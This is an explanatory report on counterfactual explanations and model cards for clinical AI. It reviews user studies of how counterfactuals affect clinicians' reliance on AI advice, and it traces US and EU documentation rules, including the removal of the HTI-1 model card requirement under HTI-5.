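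The method was less convincing with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. When the software turned a diseased OCT scan into a healthy one, ophthalmologists picked out the generated scan 66.7% of the time. The software tended to fill in the cavities caused by disease without restoring the retina's normal thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture rather than thickness. If so, the unrealistic scans revealed this reliance on texture, which more realistic ones might have hidden.

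An image can also look real without explaining any model. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, erased lesions from mammograms and filled the gaps with healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience, who did not know which images were altered, rated the altered images only slightly lower than real healthy mammograms. But no classifier guided the changes, and the researchers did not check whether a classifier changed its answer for each altered mammogram. They made the images as extra training data. The images show how a breast might have looked without the lesion, so they are counterfactuals in the everyday sense, but they are not counterfactual explanations of an AI system's answer.

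Researchers can also choose a change to an image and test whether a classifier responds to it. For example, they could remove a pacemaker from a chest X-ray and check whether the predicted diagnosis changes. If the pacemaker is irrelevant to the disease, the diagnosis should stay the same. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, report that their generated X-rays can reveal when a classifier relies on such irrelevant features. They also identify obstacles to using these methods in healthcare, including a shortage of labelled images and differences between datasets. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a method that uses only the classifier and is meant to help clinicians understand how a model fails. The paper leaves the question of whether clinicians find its images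 useful to future research.

### Unstable counterfactuals and explanation cards

Because the software looks for the smallest change, it usually stops just past the point where the model's answer switches. Another small change can then reverse the answer. With a BMI of 33.3, the estimated risk for the man in the example would be just below 50% at age 60 but 51% at 61. A larger reduction, to a BMI of 32, would keep the estimate below 50% until he turned 64.

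With this model, a lower BMI always means a lower estimated risk. A more complex model could estimate a risk below 50% at a BMI of 33 and above 50% at a BMI of 31. The counterfactual "At a BMI of 33, the answer would have been different" would still be true, but a clinician who assumed that the estimate would be even lower at 31 would be wrong. She cannot tell from the counterfactual alone which kind of model she is using.

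Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that people read guarantees into counterfactuals without noticing. People may assume that going further in the suggested direction also works (monotonicity), that the counterfactual still holds after small changes in other features, or that the same change would work for similar people. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither of the last two properties gives no reliable information about how the model behaves more generally, even if monotonicity holds.

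They propose that whoever provides the explanation should check these properties and report them on an explanation card. A model card describes a whole AI system, whereas an explanation card accompanies the explanation of a single prediction. In their example, a bank advises a rejected loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, the currency in the dataset. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger sum, provided that she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card also describes similar applicants who would receive the same advice.

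A card for the man in the example could state that the model's estimate is below 50% for any BMI under 32 combined with any age under 64. This guarantee is only about the model, so a clinician could read it correctly and still overestimate how much weight loss would help the man. The card would therefore also need a warning like the one in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors, but theirs accompanies SHAP, a different kind of explanation that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. In their example, a doctor examines a model's heart disease prediction for a 43-year-old. The card covers the 50 most similar patients and shows how much the predicted risk could shift if their ages changed. If that range is too wide, the doctor knows not to read the age contributions as the effect of age on the prediction.

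The proposal covers models that use tables of measurements, not images, so it offers no equivalent guarantee for a redrawn image of a retina. Günther and colleagues have left user studies of whether the cards prevent misreading to future work.

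## Do counterfactual explanations help clinicians judge AI advice?

Knowing what would have changed the AI's answer might prompt a clinician to ask whether the answer is right. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, proposed using counterfactuals to reduce over-reliance. They argue that people tend to check AI advice with mental shortcuts, and that feature highlights, such as heatmaps, make it easy to find support for the advice. Thinking about how the answer could change should take more careful analysis.

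A counterfactual could also make clinicians doubt good and bad advice alike, or make a wrong answer more convincing. Most papers on counterfactuals don't test for any of these effects. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a count by Delaney and colleagues, who found that only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals evaluated it with users.

### Seven therapists and an AI that was usually wrong

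Lee and Chew tested their hypothesis in stroke rehabilitation. Seven therapists, with almost 13 years' experience on average, and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning sideways. One expert therapist's scores served as the reference standard.

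Participants assessed eight cases with each of two displays, in random order. They scored each case, saw the AI's score with an explanation, and then gave a final score. One display charted the three measurements that most influenced the AI's score, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other had the same chart plus written counterfactuals, for example, that the AI's score would drop from 2 (full range of motion) to 0 (limited) if two measurements of shoulder and elbow movement fell to certain values.

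With each display, the AI was right in three cases and wrong in five. The table compares participants' results with the chart alone and with the chart plus counterfactuals. The denominators are based on the number of participants and cases.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores rejected | 11 more of 35 | 28 more of 50 |
| Right AI scores rejected | 6 more of 21 | 4 more of 30 |
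| Right decisions overall | 5 more of 56 | 24 more of 80 |
| Time per case | 70 s instead of 49 s | 80 s instead of 63 s |

With counterfactuals, the overall gain in right decisions was 21% (29 of 136), after subtracting the cases where participants newly rejected right advice. The paper's abstract mislabels this figure as the reduction in over-reliance.

With counterfactuals, the therapists rejected the AI's wrong scores 31 percentage points more often, but they also rejected its right scores 29 points more often. They became more sceptical of the AI without becoming much better at telling good advice from bad. They still made more right decisions because most of the advice was wrong.

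If the therapists reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, the counterfactuals would cost them about 17 right decisions in every 100. They would benefit only if the AI was right less than about 52% of the time. For the laypeople, who were more selective, the break-even point is about 81%. Therapists might reject fewer scores from an AI that made fewer mistakes, so these figures are rough. But Lee and Chew's model normally performs far better than it did in the experiment. In earlier testing it had F1 scores of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.)

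The change in participants' accuracy after they saw the advice suggests a smaller effect than the number of wrong scores they rejected. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals, a difference of 5.8. Laypeople's F1 scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0, a difference of 4.0. These differences look small beside the rise in rejected wrong scores, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. One possible reason is that participants were already more accurate on the cases in the counterfactual condition before they saw any advice. The counts would then include a difference that the explanations didn't cause.

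The experiment also had no condition that showed only the AI's score. Lee and Chew cite earlier studies in which feature highlights increased over-reliance, so the counterfactuals may partly have offset over-reliance caused by the chart. A hospital that shows only the AI's answer can't conclude from this study that adding counterfactuals would help.

Participants rated their trust in the AI at about 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and a general increase in scepticism would also lower it. If the AI had been right 75% of the time, the same ratings would have made the chart alone look better calibrated.

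The study shows that experts can use such a display and that it may change their decisions, but seven therapists are too few to establish how much it helps therapists in general. Even if six of the seven improved, the result would be compatible with chance (p = 0.125 in a two-sided sign test). The therapists' gain of five right decisions fell short of the usual threshold for significance (reported as p < 0.1). The laypeople's gain was significant, but wrong advice misled them more to begin with, so their result is a poor guide to how much experts would benefit.

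### The cost of extra thought

Counterfactuals added 21 seconds to the therapists' time per case, an increase of 43%. Therapists may have spent some of that time on the critical thinking that Lee and Chew hoped for, and some may have been spent reading. One therapist wrote that the text "could be more confusing". On average, participants found the chart alone more useful and less frustrating, and were more willing to use it in practice, but they were about evenly divided on which display they preferred. Some therapists valued the counterfactuals as a second view or as a way to settle doubts.

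The chart was graphical and the counterfactuals were verbal, so a better design might reduce the delay. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) examined the design of counterfactuals for a model that sorts patients into low and high risk. The researchers showed a group of experts a counterfactual as a detailed matrix and as a simplified chart, to learn how complexity affected how well the experts could interpret it. Clinicians need to understand a counterfactual before it can improve their decisions, but testing whether they understand it doesn't measure those decisions.

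A chatbot could explain the counterfactual in conversation, but then users would have to judge the chatbot's advice too. *Show Me How* (2025) tested this with novices. The study did not measure over-reliance directly, but the way they used the chatbot suggested that they accepted its answers too readily. Participants who knew more about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious.

Showing an explanation only when it is most needed would also save time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation. These differ from counterfactuals but are also meant to make users think twice. When users saw them only at moments of high trust in the AI, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8–20%, depending on the task. The benefit was smaller when users saw them every time, and in one setting highly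 trusting users did worse than with no counter-explanations. The researchers suggest that people examine such arguments less closely when they always appear. If the same is true of counterfactuals, showing one with every case would take more time than showing them selectively and might help less.

### Two radiologists and a moving X-ray

For images, a counterfactual can be an animation. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, made short looping videos in which the features behind an AI's finding gradually disappear from a chest X-ray. If the AI has reported an enlarged heart, for instance, the heart shrinks.

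Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years' experience, examined 240 X-rays on which a classifier had predicted one of six findings. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three conventional heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap of the changes, and each time rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. A helpful explanation would raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in incorrect ones.

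*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, gives separate results for masses and for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The figures for the other four findings can be calculated from the overall averages.

| Finding | Change in confidence when the AI was right | Change in confidence when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
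| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Other four findings, on average | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |

The overall increase in confidence was statistically significant for right predictions (p = 0.01) but not for wrong ones (p = 0.57). This does not prove that the videos helped the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones, because the two increases differed by only 0.11 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published figures and assuming independent ratings, runs from about −0.07 to 0.29. For the other four findings, the videos raised confidence about equally whether the AI was right or wrong.

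The result for masses has a plausible explanation. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. The port shrank in the video, so the radiologist could see the mistake at once. But masses and atelectasis stood out only after the researchers looked at all six findings, and the best results in a group tend to look better than they are, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

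Both radiologists preferred the videos, and one called them more intuitive. Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in the false positives to fall, and warn that the result raises concerns about overconfidence. They note that some reference labels may have been wrong, so some "false positives" may have been correct. One of the radiologists appears to have co-written the paper, and both could see which kind of explanation they were rating.

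The experiment did not collect diagnoses or report time per case. A radiologist whose confidence rises by 0.15 points on a five-point scale may well make the same decision as before.

### Predicting the AI's answer

*GANterfactual* describes a larger experiment with clearer benefits, using 118 people recruited online. But the participants were not clinicians, and only eight had any experience in healthcare. The AI classified chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or healthy lungs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each shown a different kind of explanation. One group saw counterfactual X-rays. Another saw LIME output, which highlights the image patches that most influenced the prediction. The third saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the prediction back through the network to individual pixels.

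Participants looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the AI had misclassified. They moved a slider to blend the original X-ray into the explanation and then predicted the AI's answer. Those shown counterfactuals predicted it much more accurately than those shown LRP (by 1.47 standard deviations) or LIME (by 1.55). They were also more satisfied with the explanations (by 0.70 standard deviations compared with LRP and 0.64 compared with LIME).

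Part of the gain in prediction may come from the form of the explanation, because a counterfactual always moves the image towards the opposite diagnosis. If the lungs become clearer as the participant moves the slider, for example, the AI's answer must have been "pneumonia". A participant could therefore work out the answer without understanding much about the model, whereas heatmaps don't give this clue. In a hospital the AI's answer is usually on the screen already, so predicting it has no practical value in itself.

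This objection applies less to a separate question, which asked participants to describe in their own words what they thought the AI relied on. The researchers checked whether the answers mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs, which defined pneumonia in the training data. The counterfactual group did better than both other groups. People who had seen heatmaps often named organs or areas, such as the abdomen or the spine. Cloudy and clear lungs are in the same place, so people looking at a heatmap have to guess which feature of that place matters.

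The counterfactual group trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group (p = 0.07). The LIME group understood the AI far less well, so the researchers suggest the group's trust may have been unjustified.

Before predicting the AI's answer, participants in the experiment said whether they thought the patient had pneumonia. The researchers added this question because people in a pilot study tended to assume that the AI reasoned as they did. But the paper does not report how accurate these diagnoses were, whether they differed between the explanations, or how long each case took. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactuals can help laypeople understand an image classifier, but it does not show that they improve diagnosis.

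Clinicians might also gain less understanding from these images. The researchers trained their software to make changes so strong that the classifier would predict the opposite diagnosis with full confidence. They chose strong changes for people who would miss fine details, and they expect that experts could find them exaggerated.

### Altered X-rays as teaching material

Counterfactual images could also help train clinicians before any AI gives them advice. A student who sees the same chest with and without pneumonia can concentrate on the disease, because the ribs, heart and body shape stay the same. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention training as one possible use of their retinal images.

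Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, tested chest X-rays altered in this way on 26 medical students and 16 doctors. The images showed healthy lungs, pneumonia or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The online session took about an hour and had four blocks of trials.

| Block | Task | Average score |
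|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose between two diagnoses for one X-ray | 61.9 for the first 18 X-rays, about 63 for the next 18 |
| 2 | See a real X-ray, then pick which of two altered versions shows a named condition | 67.0 |
| 3 | Pick the real X-ray from a pair showing the same patient | 67.4 |
| 4 | Judge whether an X-ray is real, then choose follow-up actions | 63.7 for judging whether it was real |

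These accuracy scores measure how close participants' answers were to the correct end of a 0–100 slider, not the percentage of answers they got right. Someone who scored 67 on every trial would get the same overall score as someone who was completely certain every time and right in 67% of trials. A slider left in the middle would score 50.

The best evidence of learning comes from block 2, where scores rose by 6.8% between the first and second halves (p = 0.04). Participants received no feedback, so they may have been getting used to an unfamiliar task. The study had no comparison group that practised with ordinary X-rays. Participants also did not diagnose new, real X-rays after block 2, so nobody knows whether any improvement would carry over to patients. Mohr and colleagues suggest that counterfactual X-rays may be a highly effective teaching resource, but their experiment is not enough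 to support that. A suitable trial would randomly assign students to practise with altered X-rays of the same patient or with X-rays of different patients, give both groups feedback, and then test them on new, real X-rays.

Block 3 measured how realistic the images are, not whether they improve diagnosis. Whether a student can spot an altered X-ray doesn't show whether they learned from it.

In block 1, participants were less accurate on the AI-generated X-rays than on the real ones (p < 0.001). After the first 18 X-rays, the researchers told them that some of the remaining ones would be AI-generated. Mohr and colleagues think the software may leave out subtle signs of disease or add artefacts. If it adds artefacts, students who practise on such images could learn to look for them.

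In block 4, participants chose from six follow-up actions, such as blood tests or medication, and could revise their choices after learning whether the X-ray was real. They made more changes when the X-ray turned out to be generated, but they were not significantly more likely to make at least one change (p = 0.28). The researchers did not judge whether the changes were correct.

No AI system gave participants a diagnosis that they could accept or reject, so the study provides no evidence about over-reliance. A score of 67 for recognising generated X-rays does not measure how well participants would diagnose with AI.

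### Auditing a model for spurious cues

Counterfactuals can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant to the disease, like the metal token on X-rays mentioned earlier. People who develop or approve an AI system can review many counterfactuals to see which features change repeatedly.

Cohen and colleagues' radiologists found a likely example when they noticed that the classifier struggled with pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. One of them suspected that it sometimes reported a pneumothorax just because the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. A classifier that relies on tubes can do well in testing if many of the test patients have already been treated, but it could then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

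Other results from the same paper fit this suspicion. The classifier separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. But the areas that influenced it overlapped by only 1% to 3% with the areas where experts had marked the disease, depending on the explanation method. Cohen and colleagues point out that the experts' markings could be wrong instead, or the classifier may have relied on another disease that often accompanies pneumothorax. The classifier also used images only 224 pixels wide, in which fine detail at the edge of the lung is hard to see.

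Reviewers can also compare two models on the same X-ray. When Cohen and colleagues did this for enlarged hearts, one classifier seemed to rely mostly on the right side of the heart and the other on both sides. Both had an AUC of 0.90, so their test results alone would not have revealed the difference.

This kind of review requires medical knowledge, because someone has to recognise what has changed and decide whether it should matter. *Explaining counterfactual images* (Traynis, 2023) describes how physicians can help audit a classifier by identifying medically meaningful features in counterfactual images, with skin images as the example. For *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), researchers adapted a method by Lang and colleagues to chest X-rays and asked radiologists from their university hospital whether the resulting counterfactuals were clinically relevant.

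A clinician with one patient is in a weaker position than a reviewer. She may notice that a port shrinks in the video and dismiss the AI's report of a mass. But if the change is subtler, such as a slight difference in brightness, she cannot tell from a single image whether the model often relies on it. She also has less time, and she cannot retrain the model or withdraw it from use.

Even for a reviewer, reassuring counterfactuals do not prove that a model does not rely on spurious cues. Cohen and colleagues' software compresses each X-ray and redraws it, so it can only show changes to features it is able to redraw. For X-rays that had the finding, redrawing them without any deliberate change lowered the classifiers' predictions by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Redrawing had evidently removed some of the features that the classifiers relied on, so the videos could not show them.

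Counterfactuals are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test next. A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on chest tubes can measure how often it detects a pneumothorax in patients with and without a tube. If it does much worse in patients without a tube, the developers can retrain it or document the weakness so that clinicians don't have to discover it themselves.

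## What does a model card tell a clinician, and who requires one?

If a reviewer finds that a classifier misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube, the model card is the obvious place to record it, because one line there can warn everyone who later uses the classifier. But the warning has to reach the clinician making the decision, and the first model cards were not written with clinicians in mind.

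### From AI developers to the ward

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people choosing between AI models to compare more than overall accuracy, especially how well each model works for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that their two sample cards described non-medical models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic language.

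*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists nine sections in the original model card. The first two identify the model and state its intended use. The third lists "factors" (the groups, equipment and conditions that might affect performance), and another names the metrics. Separate sections describe the test data and the training data, and the quantitative analyses give the results for each factor. The last two sections cover ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to use the cards to compare models, and policymakers to use them to learn what to ask about a model.

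A doctor on a busy ward needs less information, and needs it faster. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, cut the document to one page. Their "Model Facts" label explains how and when clinicians should, and should not, use a model's output in making decisions. Its fields, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, include the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates the risk score, its validation and performance, directions for use, and warnings.

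The warnings can matter more than the performance figures. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes an earlier fact sheet from the same university, Duke, for a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The sheet warns staff not to use the prediction to decide who gets an intensive care bed, or to limit anyone's care. The model was trained on data from patients who had been treated, and treatment lowers the risk of death, so the prediction may understate the risk for a patient whose care is limited.

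The paper cites an older model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Their risk was lower because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A doctor who denied such a patient an intensive care bed because of a low risk score would be removing the care that made the score low. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal this danger, because the model correctly predicted what happened to people under the usual care.

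The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, released a draft of its own model card, the *Applied Model Card Template* (2024), in November 2024. The card is aimed mainly at buyers. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare* that health systems should use the cards when they purchase AI. CHAI now runs a public registry, described in its *Applied Model Card*, where anyone can read the published cards. Vendors fill in the cards themselves through an online form, so the entries are the vendors' own accounts.

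### Which entry helps with which decision

The table shows what a card for the lung nodule system in the earlier example might contain. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding | A scanner manufacturer paid for the development | Whether to buy |
| Version and update schedule | Version 2.1, retested after every update | Whether to buy, and later whether the card is still current |
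| Training data | Scans from three city hospitals | Whether to buy |
| Intended use | Nodules in adults, with a radiologist making the diagnosis | Whether to use it for this patient |
| Warnings | No tests on people with previous lung surgery | Whether to use it for this patient |
| Test results | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90%; 20% of test patients had cancer | How far to believe this result |
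| Results by subgroup | Sensitivity 60% for very small nodules | How far to believe this result |

A hospital's purchasing committee can find out whether its patients resemble those at the three city hospitals. A clinician reading a scan can't do much with that information, but she can easily check whether her patient has had lung surgery.

The subgroup entry helps a clinician judge how far to trust a "benign" answer. Suppose that 20% of nodules are cancers, whatever their size. In 1,000 patients, an AI with 90% sensitivity misses 20 cancers and gives 740 "benign" answers, so 2.7% of those answers are wrong. With 60% sensitivity, it misses 80 cancers and gives 800 "benign" answers, so 10% are wrong. A clinician who knows this might order a repeat scan for a very small nodule even though the AI has called it benign.

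CHAI's template has separate sections for results on fairness and equity and on safety and reliability. For each, the vendor states the purpose of the measure, the result and how to interpret it, and describes the test data and the validation process. The template also has space for clinical trials and peer-reviewed publications. This matters because you can't tell from the AI's own sensitivity how accurate clinicians are when they use it. In the earlier reader studies, clinicians rejected some of the AI's correct answers and accepted some wrong ones.

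A one-page model card can hardly serve a purchasing committee, a doctor and a patient equally well. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025) consider what each group needs to know and discuss layered cards in *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety*. A doctor might first see only the intended use, warnings and main results, then click to read about the training data.

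*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards for AI models of all kinds and found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This result may not carry over to medicine, because most people who download such models are presumably developers, and a hospital's purchase involves contracts, prices and safety reviews.

### A positive result means little without the prevalence

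Sensitivity and specificity describe how often the AI is right about people whose condition is already known. A clinician has the opposite problem. She knows the AI's answer and wants to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. For a positive result, this probability is called the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

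The effect is easier to see with 1,000 patients and a system whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Specialist clinic, prevalence 20% | Screening programme, prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
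| Negative results that are right | 720 of 740 (97%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |

The AI is the same in both places, but in the screening programme five out of six positive results are false alarms. Far more people in that group are healthy, so a false positive rate of 10% produces many more false alarms than there are cases of the disease. Sending every patient with a positive result for a biopsy would be reasonable in the other place, but in the screening programme it would harm many healthy people.

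If the card gives only sensitivity and specificity, the clinician can work out the PPV if she knows the prevalence among her own patients and remembers the formula. If the card gives only a PPV of 69%, without the prevalence in the test group, she can't tell whether the figure applies to her clinic. A developer could also make the system look better by testing it on a group in which half the patients are ill, which would raise the PPV to 90%.

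Overall accuracy is no better as a summary. The system is right for 90% of patients in both places, but at a prevalence of 2%, a program that called everyone healthy would be right for 98% of patients and miss every case.

The same problem affects a score such as "malignant, 78%". Suppose the developers adjusted the scores to match the true rate of cancer in a clinic where 20% of nodules are malignant. In a clinic where only 2% are malignant, the odds of cancer before the scan are 0.0204 instead of 0.25, which is 12.25 times lower. A score of 78% corresponds to odds of about 3.5. Dividing by 12.25 gives odds of 0.29, or a probability of about 22%. For the 61-year-old with the lung nodule, that difference could determine whether the next step is a biopsy or a repeat scan.

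This calculation assumes that cancers look the same in both clinics, and that harmless nodules do too, which may not be true. A screening programme finds more early cancers, which are harder to see, so sensitivity may be lower there as well. A careful developer would therefore report results from more than one setting and give the PPV at several prevalences, so that a clinician could look up the one closest to her clinic's. Neither the nine sections of the original card nor the categories in the US rule described below mention prevalence by name, though a thorough description of the test data would include it.

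### The US rule that ends on 28 December 2026

The main US requirement for this kind of documentation applies to electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software through a voluntary programme, but providers need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having it, according to survey data in The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

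Under a rule known as HTI-1, vendors of certified software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" since 1 January 2025 for the predictive tools they supply, such as an alert for sepsis. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) groups the disclosures into nine categories:

- purpose
- details of the tool and its output
- uses the developer cautions against
- development data
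- steps taken to ensure fairness
- external validation
- performance measures
- maintenance
- update schedule

Vendors must describe all this in plain language, either on the screen or through a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. They must also apply risk management to the tools.

HTI-1 drew on Duke's one-page label. Duke's innovation institute, DIHI, later added a few fields to satisfy the rule and published the new version as *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. ONC also promoted the new information to doctors and nurses in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), where it encouraged them to tell their managers and software vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

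On 29 December 2025, about a year after the duty began, HHS proposed to abolish it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed rule known as HTI-5. The rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. One revision was to "fully remove" the AI model card requirements, in ONC's words. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

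The HTI-5 proposed rule received more than 6,400 public comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria instead of the planned 34 and keeps the privacy and security criteria that ONC had wanted to drop, but it still removes the model card requirements. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists the deleted paragraphs, which cover the source attributes, users' ability to access and modify them, and risk management. The change takes effect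 on 28 December 2026, and HTI-1's duties apply until then.

### Was ONC right to drop it?

ONC's main reason was that clinicians seldom opened the cards during care. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the decision. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save about $1.55 billion, so that figure is a poor guide to what the model cards cost.

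The National Law Review notes that the claim about clinicians rests on reports from developers. Developers can easily count how often users open a page in their software, but they also bear the cost of writing it. Even if the claim is accurate, it is a better argument against showing clinicians the cards than against requiring them. Most of HTI-1's nine categories, including development data, external validation and the update schedule, mainly help a hospital decide whether to buy or keep a tool. Nonalgorithmic reports that some public commenters made this point and named hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams as the real readers.

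ONC's argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because the FDA doesn't review many of the tools built into health records as medical devices. According to the blog, the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard left for those tools.

Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to make the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and to ask for them again with every update, and they can use Duke's free template to do so. Vendors are more likely to agree when the hospital system is larger. The Legal 500 reports that commenters worried that providers would have to check products themselves, and that developers might charge extra for functions that are no longer required. ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will invest their savings rather than lower prices.

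Before the final rule was published, The Regulatory Review suggested a different reform, which would have kept the disclosures in a machine-readable form as part of a system for continuously monitoring AI tools. Developers write model cards before they know how a tool will perform in a particular hospital, and this reform would address that weakness.

A Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment, produced evidence that a model card written before the launch could not have included. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from reporting on government records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. Such a card could have disclosed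 that the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials, which is a good reason for model cards to have a field for funding.

The US requirement could return in some form. According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6. It's unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

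### Medical devices and the FDA's sample card

The lung nodule system falls under different rules from a sepsis alert in the health record. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) sets out four criteria that decision-support software must meet under US law to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images. The nodule system reads CT scans, so the FDA regulates it as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out that devices are a subset of the AI applications used in health care.

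The FDA has proposed model cards for AI-enabled devices but does not require them. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes a sample model card and a sample 510(k) summary that contains one. A 510(k) is the usual application to sell a device similar to one already on the market, and the FDA makes the summaries public. If manufacturers followed the sample, hospitals could read the card before speaking to a salesperson, and clinicians could look up the card for a system their hospital had already bought.

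The FDA marked the document "Draft – Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are nonbinding. In February 2026, Covington wrote that anyone hoping for more comprehensive AI policy from the agency would have to keep waiting.

A separate and already final FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makes the version number on a model card more important. It deals with changes to an AI device that the manufacturer plans in advance. Once the FDA has authorised such a plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application each time. A clinician could then be using a newer version than the one on her card, and its sensitivity could be different.

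### Instructions for use in the EU

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires much of the content of a model card, without using the term. Providers of high-risk AI systems must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it could endanger people's health or rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups, the data behind the system and how to interpret its output. Guidance on interpretation could reasonably include what "malignant, 78%" means at different prevalences, though the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

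Under the EU AI Act, AI systems that are medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are also high-risk. The instructions that come with a high-risk system are for the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, which then has to get the relevant parts to its clinicians. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* proposed model cards as a way to meet the Act's documentation duties when the Act was still a draft.

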